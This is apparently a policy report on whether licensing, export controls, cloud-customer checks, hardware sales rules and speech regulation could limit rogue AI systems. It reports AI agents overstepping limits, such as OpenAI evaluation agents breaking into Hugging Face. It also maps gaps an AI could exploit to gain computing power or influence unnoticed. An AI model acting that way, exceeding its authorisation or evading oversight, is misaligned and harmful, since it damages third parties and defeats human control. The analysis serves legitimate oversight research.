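In 2026, the strictest limits on AI-assisted hacking were those that companies placed on their own customers. Anthropic claimed that its model Mythos Preview could find severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that the company gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. When Anthropic later released Fable 5 to the public, it added filters that pass sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model.

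These controls are private. The developer chooses the threshold, decides which customers to trust and can change its mind, and a customer who breaks the terms risks losing an account. The filter checks each request as well as the person making it, which a licence for testers does not do. The controls have not always worked. The US government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of the launch, which prompted the June letter.

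A developer's filter cannot affect someone using another company's model or a model whose weights are free to download. It is also designed for customers. A company that runs its own agents for training or testing decides whether to restrict them at all, and the trouble in July 2026 began with such agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Baker Botts says a large number of agents gained access and calls the incident the most notable in a recent wave of breaches by autonomous systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

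OpenAI needed no licence to train the agents or to run the evaluation. Only Hugging Face's permission could have made the access lawful, and the company had not given it. If a human employee had deliberately done the same thing, prosecutors would have had an obvious suspect. Agents cannot be defendants, so prosecutors would have to show what people at OpenAI knew and intended. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and the head of the White House task force has said that developers are responsible when their products hack websites.

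Some incidents that summer did not require breaking into a computer system. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Filling in a public form is lawful for a genuine applicant, and the website accepted the entries. The task force is considering whether to require companies to report such incidents, which would inform the government after they happen.

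## Checking rented computing power

In four of the five scenarios compared above, AI systems need more computing power than they start with. Renting is the usual way to get it at short notice, and in the United States, Britain and the European Union the customer needs no licence. An American rule of November 2026 requires licences for some large rentals abroad, depending on where the customer has its headquarters, but chip suppliers and data-centre operators must apply for them, not the customer.

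### How renting works

A cloud company rents out the machines in its data centres by the hour or even by the second. The customer opens an account with an email address and usually a phone number and payment card, then chooses a machine and starts it. This can take a few minutes. Large cloud companies limit new accounts to a small number of machines, and often provide no AI chips until the customer asks for a higher limit. A customer who wants thousands of chips normally negotiates a contract with sales staff, who will want to know whether it can pay.

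These precautions are commercial and guard against fraud, unpaid bills and shortages. The main legal duty is to comply with sanctions. American, British and European providers may not serve people or companies on their governments' sanctions lists, so many check customers' names against the lists. But unlike banks, cloud companies generally have no legal duty to inspect a customer's passport first.

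Once an account exists, software does much of the renting. A shop's website may start twenty extra machines when the Christmas rush begins and switch them off in January, without any employee being involved. An AI system using its principal's account would send the same kind of commands. The provider therefore has no reason to be suspicious when no human is involved, and an identity check at sign-up won't reveal who or what is using the account a year later.

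### The American plan to identify cloud customers

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, using them for attacks and moving on before investigators could trace them.

The department published its proposal three years later, in January 2024. Providers, and foreign firms reselling their services, would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to verify who the customer was and, if it was a company, who ultimately owned it. The proposal set no minimum size and covered even free trials. Providers would not have had to fully verify American customers, but they would have had to work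 out which customers were American.

The proposal would also have made providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. This requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Executive Order 13984 was not revoked, but the identification proposal apparently never became a final rule.

It would have been a stronger check on an AI system acting alone than anything in current American cloud regulation, because a foreign account would have needed a verifiable person or company behind it. But it would not have hindered an AI system working through a genuine American company's account.

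### How the November 2026 rule works

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it treated renting them differently. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, it adds, became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

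The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to end this arrangement. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, on 19 November, while the bureau was still inviting comments. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because an executive order changed the official term.

A supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides restricted customers with more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip performance used in American export rules. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a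 data centre, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to check.

The BIS rule restricts customers whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relying on TechCrunch, lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries as embargoed. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore restricted. Jones Day describes the restricted customers more broadly, including entities merely located in those countries or controlled by people there. The rule's main test is headquarters, although suppliers must also ask about ownership and control.

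Holland & Knight notes that the rule also applies when the direct customer is unrestricted but trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one.

The 12 million limit applies to a single site or to several that share work and data as one system. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule leaves unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers. If it must, a data centre with ten small Chinese customers might need a licence even though none of them came near the limit alone.

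Chips can arrive lawfully and come under the licence requirement later. If an operator installs them for European customers and then offers enough of them to a restricted company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. WilmerHale adds that this applies to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and to American companies' data centres abroad.

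**Checks on customers.** Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, and whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead. Suppliers must also warn recipients that a later change of use may need a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS had already used customer checks this way in a January 2026 Federal Register rule on selling certain chips to China itself, which requires, among other conditions, that the recipient screen remote users.

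No licence is needed if the computing power serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify. BIS will judge other licence applications case by case, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained which factors it will consider.

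Data centres that already provided significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stress that applying by then isn't enough. Data centres that miss the deadline face "future export restrictions", which could cut them off from the next generation of chips. Legal 500 says the position of an operator still waiting for an answer on that date is unclear.

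BIS may not have the power to do all of this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended export controls to remote access through cloud services, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale find it notable that BIS went ahead without it. BIS also maintains that some rentals were illegal even before the rule, for example where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals "significant but contestable". A court could narrow the rule, but companies have to comply with it until then.

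### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training AI, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

With 16-bit numbers the chip works half as fast, so the result is the same. Aggregate TPP, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain, is simply the sum for all the chips or servers in the group:

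12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A restricted company could therefore use up to 757 H100s without triggering the rule. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so the threshold is about 95 servers. The Vanguard USA reports that TechCrunch estimated the limit at about 750 chips. For Nvidia's later B200, which has a TPP of roughly 36,000, the limit falls to 333 chips.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was more generous to small buyers. It let each recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The comparison is loose because that allowance was for buying chips and the new limit is for using them remotely.

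A cluster of 757 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second if it ran at 40% of its maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, a reasonable rate for a large training job. At that rate, training a model to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take nearly 13 months, and reaching California's 10^26 would take more than ten years. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a restricted company from training a frontier model quickly on one unlicensed rental.

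Running a model that already exists takes much less computing power. Karnofsky assumed 10^14 operations a second for each copy of a human-level system. At that rate, and at the same 40%, the 757 chips could run about 3,000 copies at once, far fewer than the hundreds of millions in his main scenario but more than the few that his scarce-AI version starts with. The threshold was a judgement about what Chinese companies could do with rented chips, so it would be a coincidence if it also marked the point at which an AI system becomes dangerous.

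### Customers outside the rule

The table shows how the rule would apply to invented customers if the suppliers and the data-centre operator knew the facts. It leaves out any other law that might apply.

| Customer and rental | Licence under the rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Beijing company's subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s in Norway | Yes | Restricted parent, about 15.8 million TPP |
| The same subsidiary rents 500 | Probably not | About 7.9 million TPP, unless other restricted customers' use counts too |
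| A French company rents 10,000 in Norway for itself | No | Headquarters in France |
| The French company uses 1,000 to train a model for the Beijing company | Yes | The computing power is for a restricted company |
| The Beijing company rents 1,000 in Virginia | No | The chips have not left the United States |
| An AI system rents 100 in Norway through a British company's account | No | Headquarters in Britain, about 1.6 million TPP |

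The Virginia example follows from the use of export law, though it looks odd in a rule meant to keep computing power from China. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the new control as applying to operators of advanced chips at data centres outside the United States. The 2024 identification proposal would have applied to American providers, so it would have required a check on the customer in the Virginia example.

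The answer in the last example would be the same if the British company were much larger and the AI system rented 10,000 chips instead of 100. Under this rule, the operator would not have to ask whether a human had approved the rental or what the machines were for.

That is not a failure by the standards of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule to keep certain foreign companies from using American technology for weapons, cyber-espionage and other military or intelligence purposes. The rule might still slow a takeover in which a Chinese company's AI system needs a large cluster abroad. But licensing officials would examine the company and its proposed use, and could approve the rental without learning anything about the AI system's aims.

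### The EU, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models and systems, and renting a computer does not by itself fall under it. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, requires cloud companies to register with national authorities, manage security risks and report serious incidents, but it creates no general duty to identify everyone who rents a machine.

Britain's rules are similar. Regulations from 2018 require larger cloud companies to register with the Information Commissioner and protect their systems, but customers do not have to register or apply for permission.

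China is stricter about identity. A company needs a telecommunications licence, which is a provider licence, to run a public cloud business there. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires providers of network access and several other online services to obtain users' real identities, and the large Chinese cloud companies verify customers' names before renting them servers on the mainland. An anonymous AI system would find it harder to open an account in China than in Britain. But a Chinese company's AI system could use an account opened under the company's real name, and a developer running agents on its own machines doesn't need a cloud account.

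### Testing whether AI systems can rent computers

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself without help. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on another machine and keeping the copy running. Separate tasks make it easier to see which step a model fails, although success on each one doesn't prove that a model could do them all in a row.

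The researchers tested five of the best models of early 2025. The models could set up machines with cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families with ten attempts at each task, and in nine families on the hardest version.

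The results are now mainly of historical interest. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that models' success on self-replication tasks had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tasks were simplified versions of the early steps, and they included the identity checks that financial services require before a customer can pay for computing power. AISI thought the models of the time were unlikely to be able to copy themselves across the real internet, which would have required completing many such steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

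Better models have come out since early 2025, so the failures from that time are weak evidence that identity checks will stop an AI system today. The successes in simulated checks may also overstate how well a system would do against a real provider, which can have its fraud department review an account a week later, ask for more evidence, or close the account when payments look wrong. Anyone who wants to rely on identity checks would need to test current models against the checks that providers use.

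### Providers that require little identification

Many providers have weaker checks than the ones in these tests. Some smaller hosting companies accept cryptocurrency and require little more than an email address. Owners of spare machines also rent them to strangers through online marketplaces. No general law in the United States, Britain or the EU requires these sellers to identify every customer before renting out a server, although sanctions still apply.

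These sellers are better suited to running copies of a finished model than to large training jobs. Training at that scale needs hundreds or thousands of top-end chips in one place with very fast connections between them, and the companies that own such clusters usually investigate customers before signing contracts with them. Copies of a finished model can work separately, so scattered machines may be enough.

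How much hardware an agent needs also depends on whose model it uses. If it sends its questions to a model on a developer's servers, the agent itself can run on an ordinary rented machine for a few dollars a month, but the developer can close its account. An agent that runs its own copy of a large model avoids that risk but has to pay for the chips. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, one server with eight H100s costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. The agent would have to earn or steal at least that much to keep a single server running.

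*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) studies software agents that control cryptocurrency wallets and run on protected hardware, which makes it hard for even their creators to interfere. Their developers regard this independence as an advantage because users don't need to trust the creator. Such an agent can hold funds for hosting without a bank account in its own name, but a human has to set up the agent, and it still needs income.

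In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked how far a population of unauthorised agents could grow by earning money and buying more computing power. They found no decisive barrier to a large population, but they were assuming a hypothetical future system good enough at making money to pay for its own growth. An agent that began with one server would be far below 12 million TPP, and the American rule would not apply to it at any size unless it was working for a company headquartered in a restricted country.

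## Checking hardware sold on the open market

A provider can switch off a computer it rents out. Buying hardware removes the provider, but someone then has to take delivery, plug the machine in and pay for electricity. Off-the-shelf hardware was essential only in the mail-order DNA scenario and optional in three others.

### What a domestic buyer needs

In the United States, Britain and the EU, a domestic buyer generally needs no licence for an AI server, a graphics card, a drone, a general-purpose robot, a machine tool, a 3D printer or ordinary laboratory equipment. The seller asks for payment and a delivery address, and must not sell to anyone on a sanctions list. The law regulates some related acts, mainly exporting the goods and flying the drones. The table applies the six questions to the most important of these rules for each item. The rules are American, except for robots.

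| Goods | Act covered | Who must comply | Threshold | What the authority checks | Where | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | Export, or transfer abroad | Exporter or supplier | Chips with a TPP of 4,800, and some below | Destination, end user and its headquarters | Outside the US, depending on country and buyer | Fines, up to 20 years in prison |
| Graphics cards | As for servers | As for servers | As for servers; only top gaming cards reach it | As for servers | As for servers | As for servers |
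| Drones | Flying outdoors | Owner and pilot | Over 250 g for hobbyists, any weight for businesses | Owner's details, pilot's knowledge | US | Fines, sometimes prison |
| General-purpose robots | Putting a machine on the market | Maker or importer | None | Safety documents, usually after sale | EU | Fines, withdrawal from sale |
| Machine tools | Export | Exporter | Precision and number of axes | Destination, end user and purpose | Outside the US, depending on country | As for servers |
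| 3D printers | Export | Exporter | Certain industrial metal printers | As for machine tools | As for machine tools | As for servers |
| Laboratory equipment | Export | Exporter | Varies by item | As for machine tools | As for machine tools | As for servers |

Governments control exports of the best machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make parts for missiles and centrifuges. Some Japanese manufacturers also fit a sensor that locks the machine if anyone moves it, and the customer must then ask the manufacturer to unlock it. This gives the manufacturer some control after the sale, which an export licence alone does not.

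Legislators have occasionally considered going further. A bill first introduced in New York in 2023 would require a criminal background check to buy a 3D printer that can make guns, but it has apparently not become law. Until 2019, Texas required a permit for some laboratory glassware to curb illegal drug production. Permits for dangerous pathogens cover the organisms and the work with them, but not the purchase of an ordinary freezer.

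### Drones and robots

Owning a drone in the United States doesn't require permission, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires owners to register drones before flying them outdoors, unless the drone weighs less than 250 grams and the owner flies only for fun. Registration costs $5 and takes a few minutes online.

Anyone who flies drones for business also needs a remote pilot certificate, which requires them to be at least 16, pass a knowledge test and undergo security vetting. Hobbyists take a free online safety test. A company that filled a warehouse with drones and never flew them outdoors would not need to register them or have a certified pilot.

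Import restrictions limit which drones are for sale. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models, though it has since made some exceptions. Shops can still sell models it approved earlier, and owners can keep flying them. The restriction affects manufacturers, especially Chinese ones, and does not require any check on the buyer.

Britain and the EU also regulate flying. Since January 2026, Britain has required a pilot to pass an online theory test before flying a drone of 100 grams or more outdoors. The EU requires operators to register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it has a camera and isn't a toy.

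An AI system cannot hold a pilot's certificate, so its principal would need a qualified human for lawful commercial flights. But a drone can usually take off whether or not its pilot is qualified. DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, used to block flights in many restricted areas, but in January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings.

No jurisdiction appears to license the ownership of general-purpose robots, and in 2025 the Chinese company Unitree began selling a small humanoid one for about $5,900. The European Parliament proposed registering some advanced robots in 2017, but the EU never set up a register. EU law does require manufacturers to show that their machines are safe. Some places also regulate where robots operate. South Korea requires a safety certificate before an outdoor delivery robot can use the pavement, and San Francisco has required permits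 for testing such robots.

### Chip licences follow the destination and the buyer

The United States decides whether a chip needs an export licence based on its performance, destination and end user. The main performance threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, also exceeds it, at about 5,285, but exporters can sometimes use an exception for chips not designed for data centres.

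A second test prevents manufacturers from avoiding the threshold by dividing one large chip into several small ones. It uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For an H100 this is:

15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is at least 5.92. Some other data-centre chips, with weaker combinations of TPP and density, fall under lighter controls.

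These thresholds don't affect sales inside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to ship H100s to China and around forty other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It doesn't need one to ship them to a German company in Germany or a Japanese company in Japan, unless it knows of a restricted use such as the large rentals described above.

A sale can require a licence because of where the buyer is headquartered, even if the destination alone would not require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May that a November 2023 rule still applied to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. Exporters had been unsure because the bureau had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had absorbed the earlier rule. Tolomia (2026) reported for Quartz that the requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries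 everywhere outside the United States.

Chinese ownership does not trigger the licence requirement for buyers inside the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose with a parent company in Shenzhen. RiCloud AI is on Nvidia's list of preferred partners, and Nvidia's filings classify sales to it as American. This year, RiCloud AI agreed to lease 300 advanced servers to a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky. The US government has not accused RiCloud AI of any wrongdoing.

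An AI system could buy a hundred H100 servers through an ordinary company in Ohio and keep them there without an export licence, though a large installation might need building permits and a bigger grid connection.

### The January 2026 change for China

Until January 2026, American officials refused licences to export advanced chips to China by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, and Nvidia's B200 is far above the limit.

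The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips. Officials still apply a presumption of refusal when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site outside China, so the company may have a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Beijing than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

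*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the policy could permit exports of up to one million chips. Officials had approved nearly 880,000 by 11 May, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues, but none had shipped by then. Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 sales to China. The number of licences granted is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power China gained from the policy.

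### How well the licences hold

Chips also reach China without licences. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). This would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, then increased it for undetected smuggling, reaching about 530,000. The second method multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, and gave about 700,000.

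The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central estimate assumes that investigators and journalists detect 25% of it, with a range of 10% to 80% based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate of diverted chips is eight times as high at 10% as at 80%.

Other estimates support this. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Epoch AI based its second method partly on that work, so the two estimates are not independent. Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Smuggling could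 explain the gap, but differences in how the two countries record trade could explain some of it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates sanctions violations, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutes among the likely recipients of restricted chips.

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. They did not charge the company. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that a contractor has since pleaded guilty. The co-founder denies the charges. The indictment dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, more than two years before the charges. It also alleges that in December 2025 an official inspected what were supposed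 to be the stored servers, after the real ones had gone to China.

Prosecutors also indicted a California businessman this year over an alleged $300 million scheme in 2023 and 2024, and he has pleaded not guilty. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation for supplying China. Nvidia had counted about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, but Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000. The Singaporean company denies wrongdoing.

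Licences have still made chips harder to get. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could order freely. But smuggling on this scale means that the licence requirement mostly raises the price and adds a risk of prosecution, rather than preventing purchases. A buyer in Ohio doesn't face the requirement at all and pays the normal price.

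### Tracking chips after the sale

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would add a check that continues after export. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The defence bill usually passes. It would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of more advanced chips, such as the B200, to China for at least 18 months.

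The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to verify that exported chips have not reached a forbidden location. The department could choose among methods such as inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips.

A trusted server can use the speed of light to check a chip's location, by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays.

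The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia has since announced that smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate Nvidia processors for government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least when customers cooperate.

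Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill's March 2026 version mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise visits. The criticism is reasonable, since the official inspection in the Super Micro case allegedly failed to reveal the diversion. However, the bill would let the Commerce Department choose something stricter.

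Even a perfect location check would confirm only that a chip was in an approved country, not what software it was running. The quoted text covers chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries, so a server that never left the United States would not need a location check.

### Could governments close sales of eight-chip servers?

Participants in an online forum disagreed about whether governments could stop rogue AI systems from paying for computing power. Much of the argument was about servers with eight H100s, which are small enough for an ordinary company to buy and powerful enough to run large models.

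One participant thought it would be hard to stop AI systems from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. An operation with more AI workers would also be easier to detect and shut down. On this view, a system could stay hidden while it was small but would struggle to do so as it grew.

The other side argued that a huge number of chips are already in circulation, that many sellers barely check identity, and that a system could recruit people to buy for it. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. Running a model takes far less power at each site than training one, so small installations would be hard to find. One participant had rented three eight-chip servers the week before without an identity check. This is only an anecdote, but it would be easy to test.

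How many servers a system needs depends heavily on the size of its model. One estimate in the debate put the weights of a future model at 5 terabytes in compressed form. An H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory:

5,000 ÷ 640 ≈ 7.8

The model would therefore need at least eight servers just to hold its weights. In the $300 million case, 100 such servers cost just over $22 million, or about $220,000 each, so eight would cost nearly $1.8 million. The servers would also need fast connections to work as one machine, and the participants calculated that an ordinary data-centre connection might or might not be fast enough. A smaller model would remove much of this difficulty.

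The two sides were closer than they first appeared. The main opponent of the view that purchases are easy to stop thought it might be hard to shut down all rogue operations, but accepted that governments could certainly limit their size. This participant also did not claim that rogue systems could obtain even 5% of the world's chips, or that the skills needed to survive would be enough for a takeover.

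The smuggling evidence gives some support to the pessimists, because large shipments got through despite a licence requirement and the threat of prison. But the smugglers had the backing of established companies and a destination where, according to Epoch AI, reselling the chips is legal. A rogue system facing restrictions in every major country would have neither advantage by default. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by making authorised test purchases from a wide range of sellers and measuring how quickly investigators find small installations they haven't been told about. They would also need to know how much memory the smallest dangerous model requires. If that model fits on one server, a limit on sales would have to block almost every purchase to stop a system like the one in Karnofsky's scarce-AI version, which starts with only a few copies.

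## Checking persuasion

Persuading someone may leave no record except a chat log, whereas buying a server leaves an invoice and a delivery address. Persuasion was essential in *AI 2027* and optional in three of the other scenarios. Most of this persuasion happens in private conversations, such as Agent-5's talks with officials, where rules on advertising and broadcasting don't apply.

### Why liberal states don't license speech

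*Freedom of Expression in the United States*, by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, recounts that until 1695 England required every printer to have a licence and to get approval from state or church authorities before publishing anything. American courts call such a requirement a prior restraint. They apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints, which the government has to justify, but they don't treat every one as unlawful.

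In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to overturn an order against the Saturday Press, a newspaper. According to Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*, the paper was virulently anti-Semitic, but its stories also exposed crimes that led to a gangster's conviction. Closing the paper for its worst pages would have suppressed those stories too. Forty years later, the court refused, by 6–3, to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War. First Amendment Watch notes that the government had failed to justify a restraint.

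A licensing office has to examine harmless speech as well as harmful speech, which *Prior Restraint and Censorship* identifies as the suffocating feature of such systems. Officials also have reason to refuse in doubtful cases, since people will blame them for what they let through and may never hear about what they stopped. An appeal may succeed too late to help the speaker. Liberal states therefore rely mainly on penalties after the event for offenses such as fraud, defamation, threats and blackmail.

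There are exceptions. Britain and the United States both license television and radio stations, which the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows, but sending an email doesn't require a broadcasting licence. FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* adds that American governments may license some businesses for reasons unrelated to speech, such as health and safety.

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it was, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Even if the output is not protected, users could challenge a licensing scheme for AI conversation because American law recognises a right to receive information.

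### Rules that make persuaders identify themselves

Several democracies require people to register or identify themselves before or soon after they try to influence others. The table lists the main types.

| Rule | Who must comply | Is there a check before speech? | Does it cover private conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lobbying register | Paid lobbyists above certain time and money thresholds | No, they have 45 days to register | Yes, with federal officials |
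| British lobbying register | Consultants who contact ministers or top civil servants for clients | Yes, registration | Yes, with those officials |
| US foreign-agent register | People doing political work for a foreign principal | Yes, registration | Yes |
| British foreign-influence register | People who agree to influence British politics for a foreign power | Usually not, they have 28 days | Yes |
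| EU political advertising rules | Sponsors and publishers | Sponsor's declaration and a label | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mainly developers of AI systems that talk to people | No, but fines afterwards | Yes |
| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot deceptively to sell something or sway a vote | No | Only on public-facing sites and apps |
| Singapore's text-message register | Organisations that send texts under a name | Yes, identity | Yes |
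| German SIM card rules | Buyers of prepaid SIM cards | Yes, identity | Yes |

None of these rules lets an official refuse permission because of what the speaker intends to say, so a lobbyist who fills in the form correctly can start work.

The American lobbying law defines a lobbyist as an individual, which presumably excludes software. It also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information. An AI adviser like Agent-5 spends much of its time answering such requests, so it could influence policy every day without anyone having to register. Foreign-agent rules apply only to those acting for a foreign principal, so they don't cover an AI system pursuing its own aims. The British lobbying register is narrower still, because it covers consultants but not staff who lobby for their own employer.

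The EU's rules on political advertising, which have applied in full since October 2025, require political advertisements to carry a label and a notice identifying who paid. They don't cover purely private messages or opinions that people express in a personal capacity. Britain requires an imprint naming the promoter on much online campaign material.

**Disclosure that a speaker is a machine.** Article 50 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering the conversations in takeover scenarios. It began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, 2026). Developers must design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50 also covers deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, the EU gave developers of systems already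 on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to generated content.

Nobody checks a conversation in advance under Article 50. A company that breaks the rule risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline*. A system working against its developer could leave out the disclosure, and the developer would pay the fine if anyone noticed.

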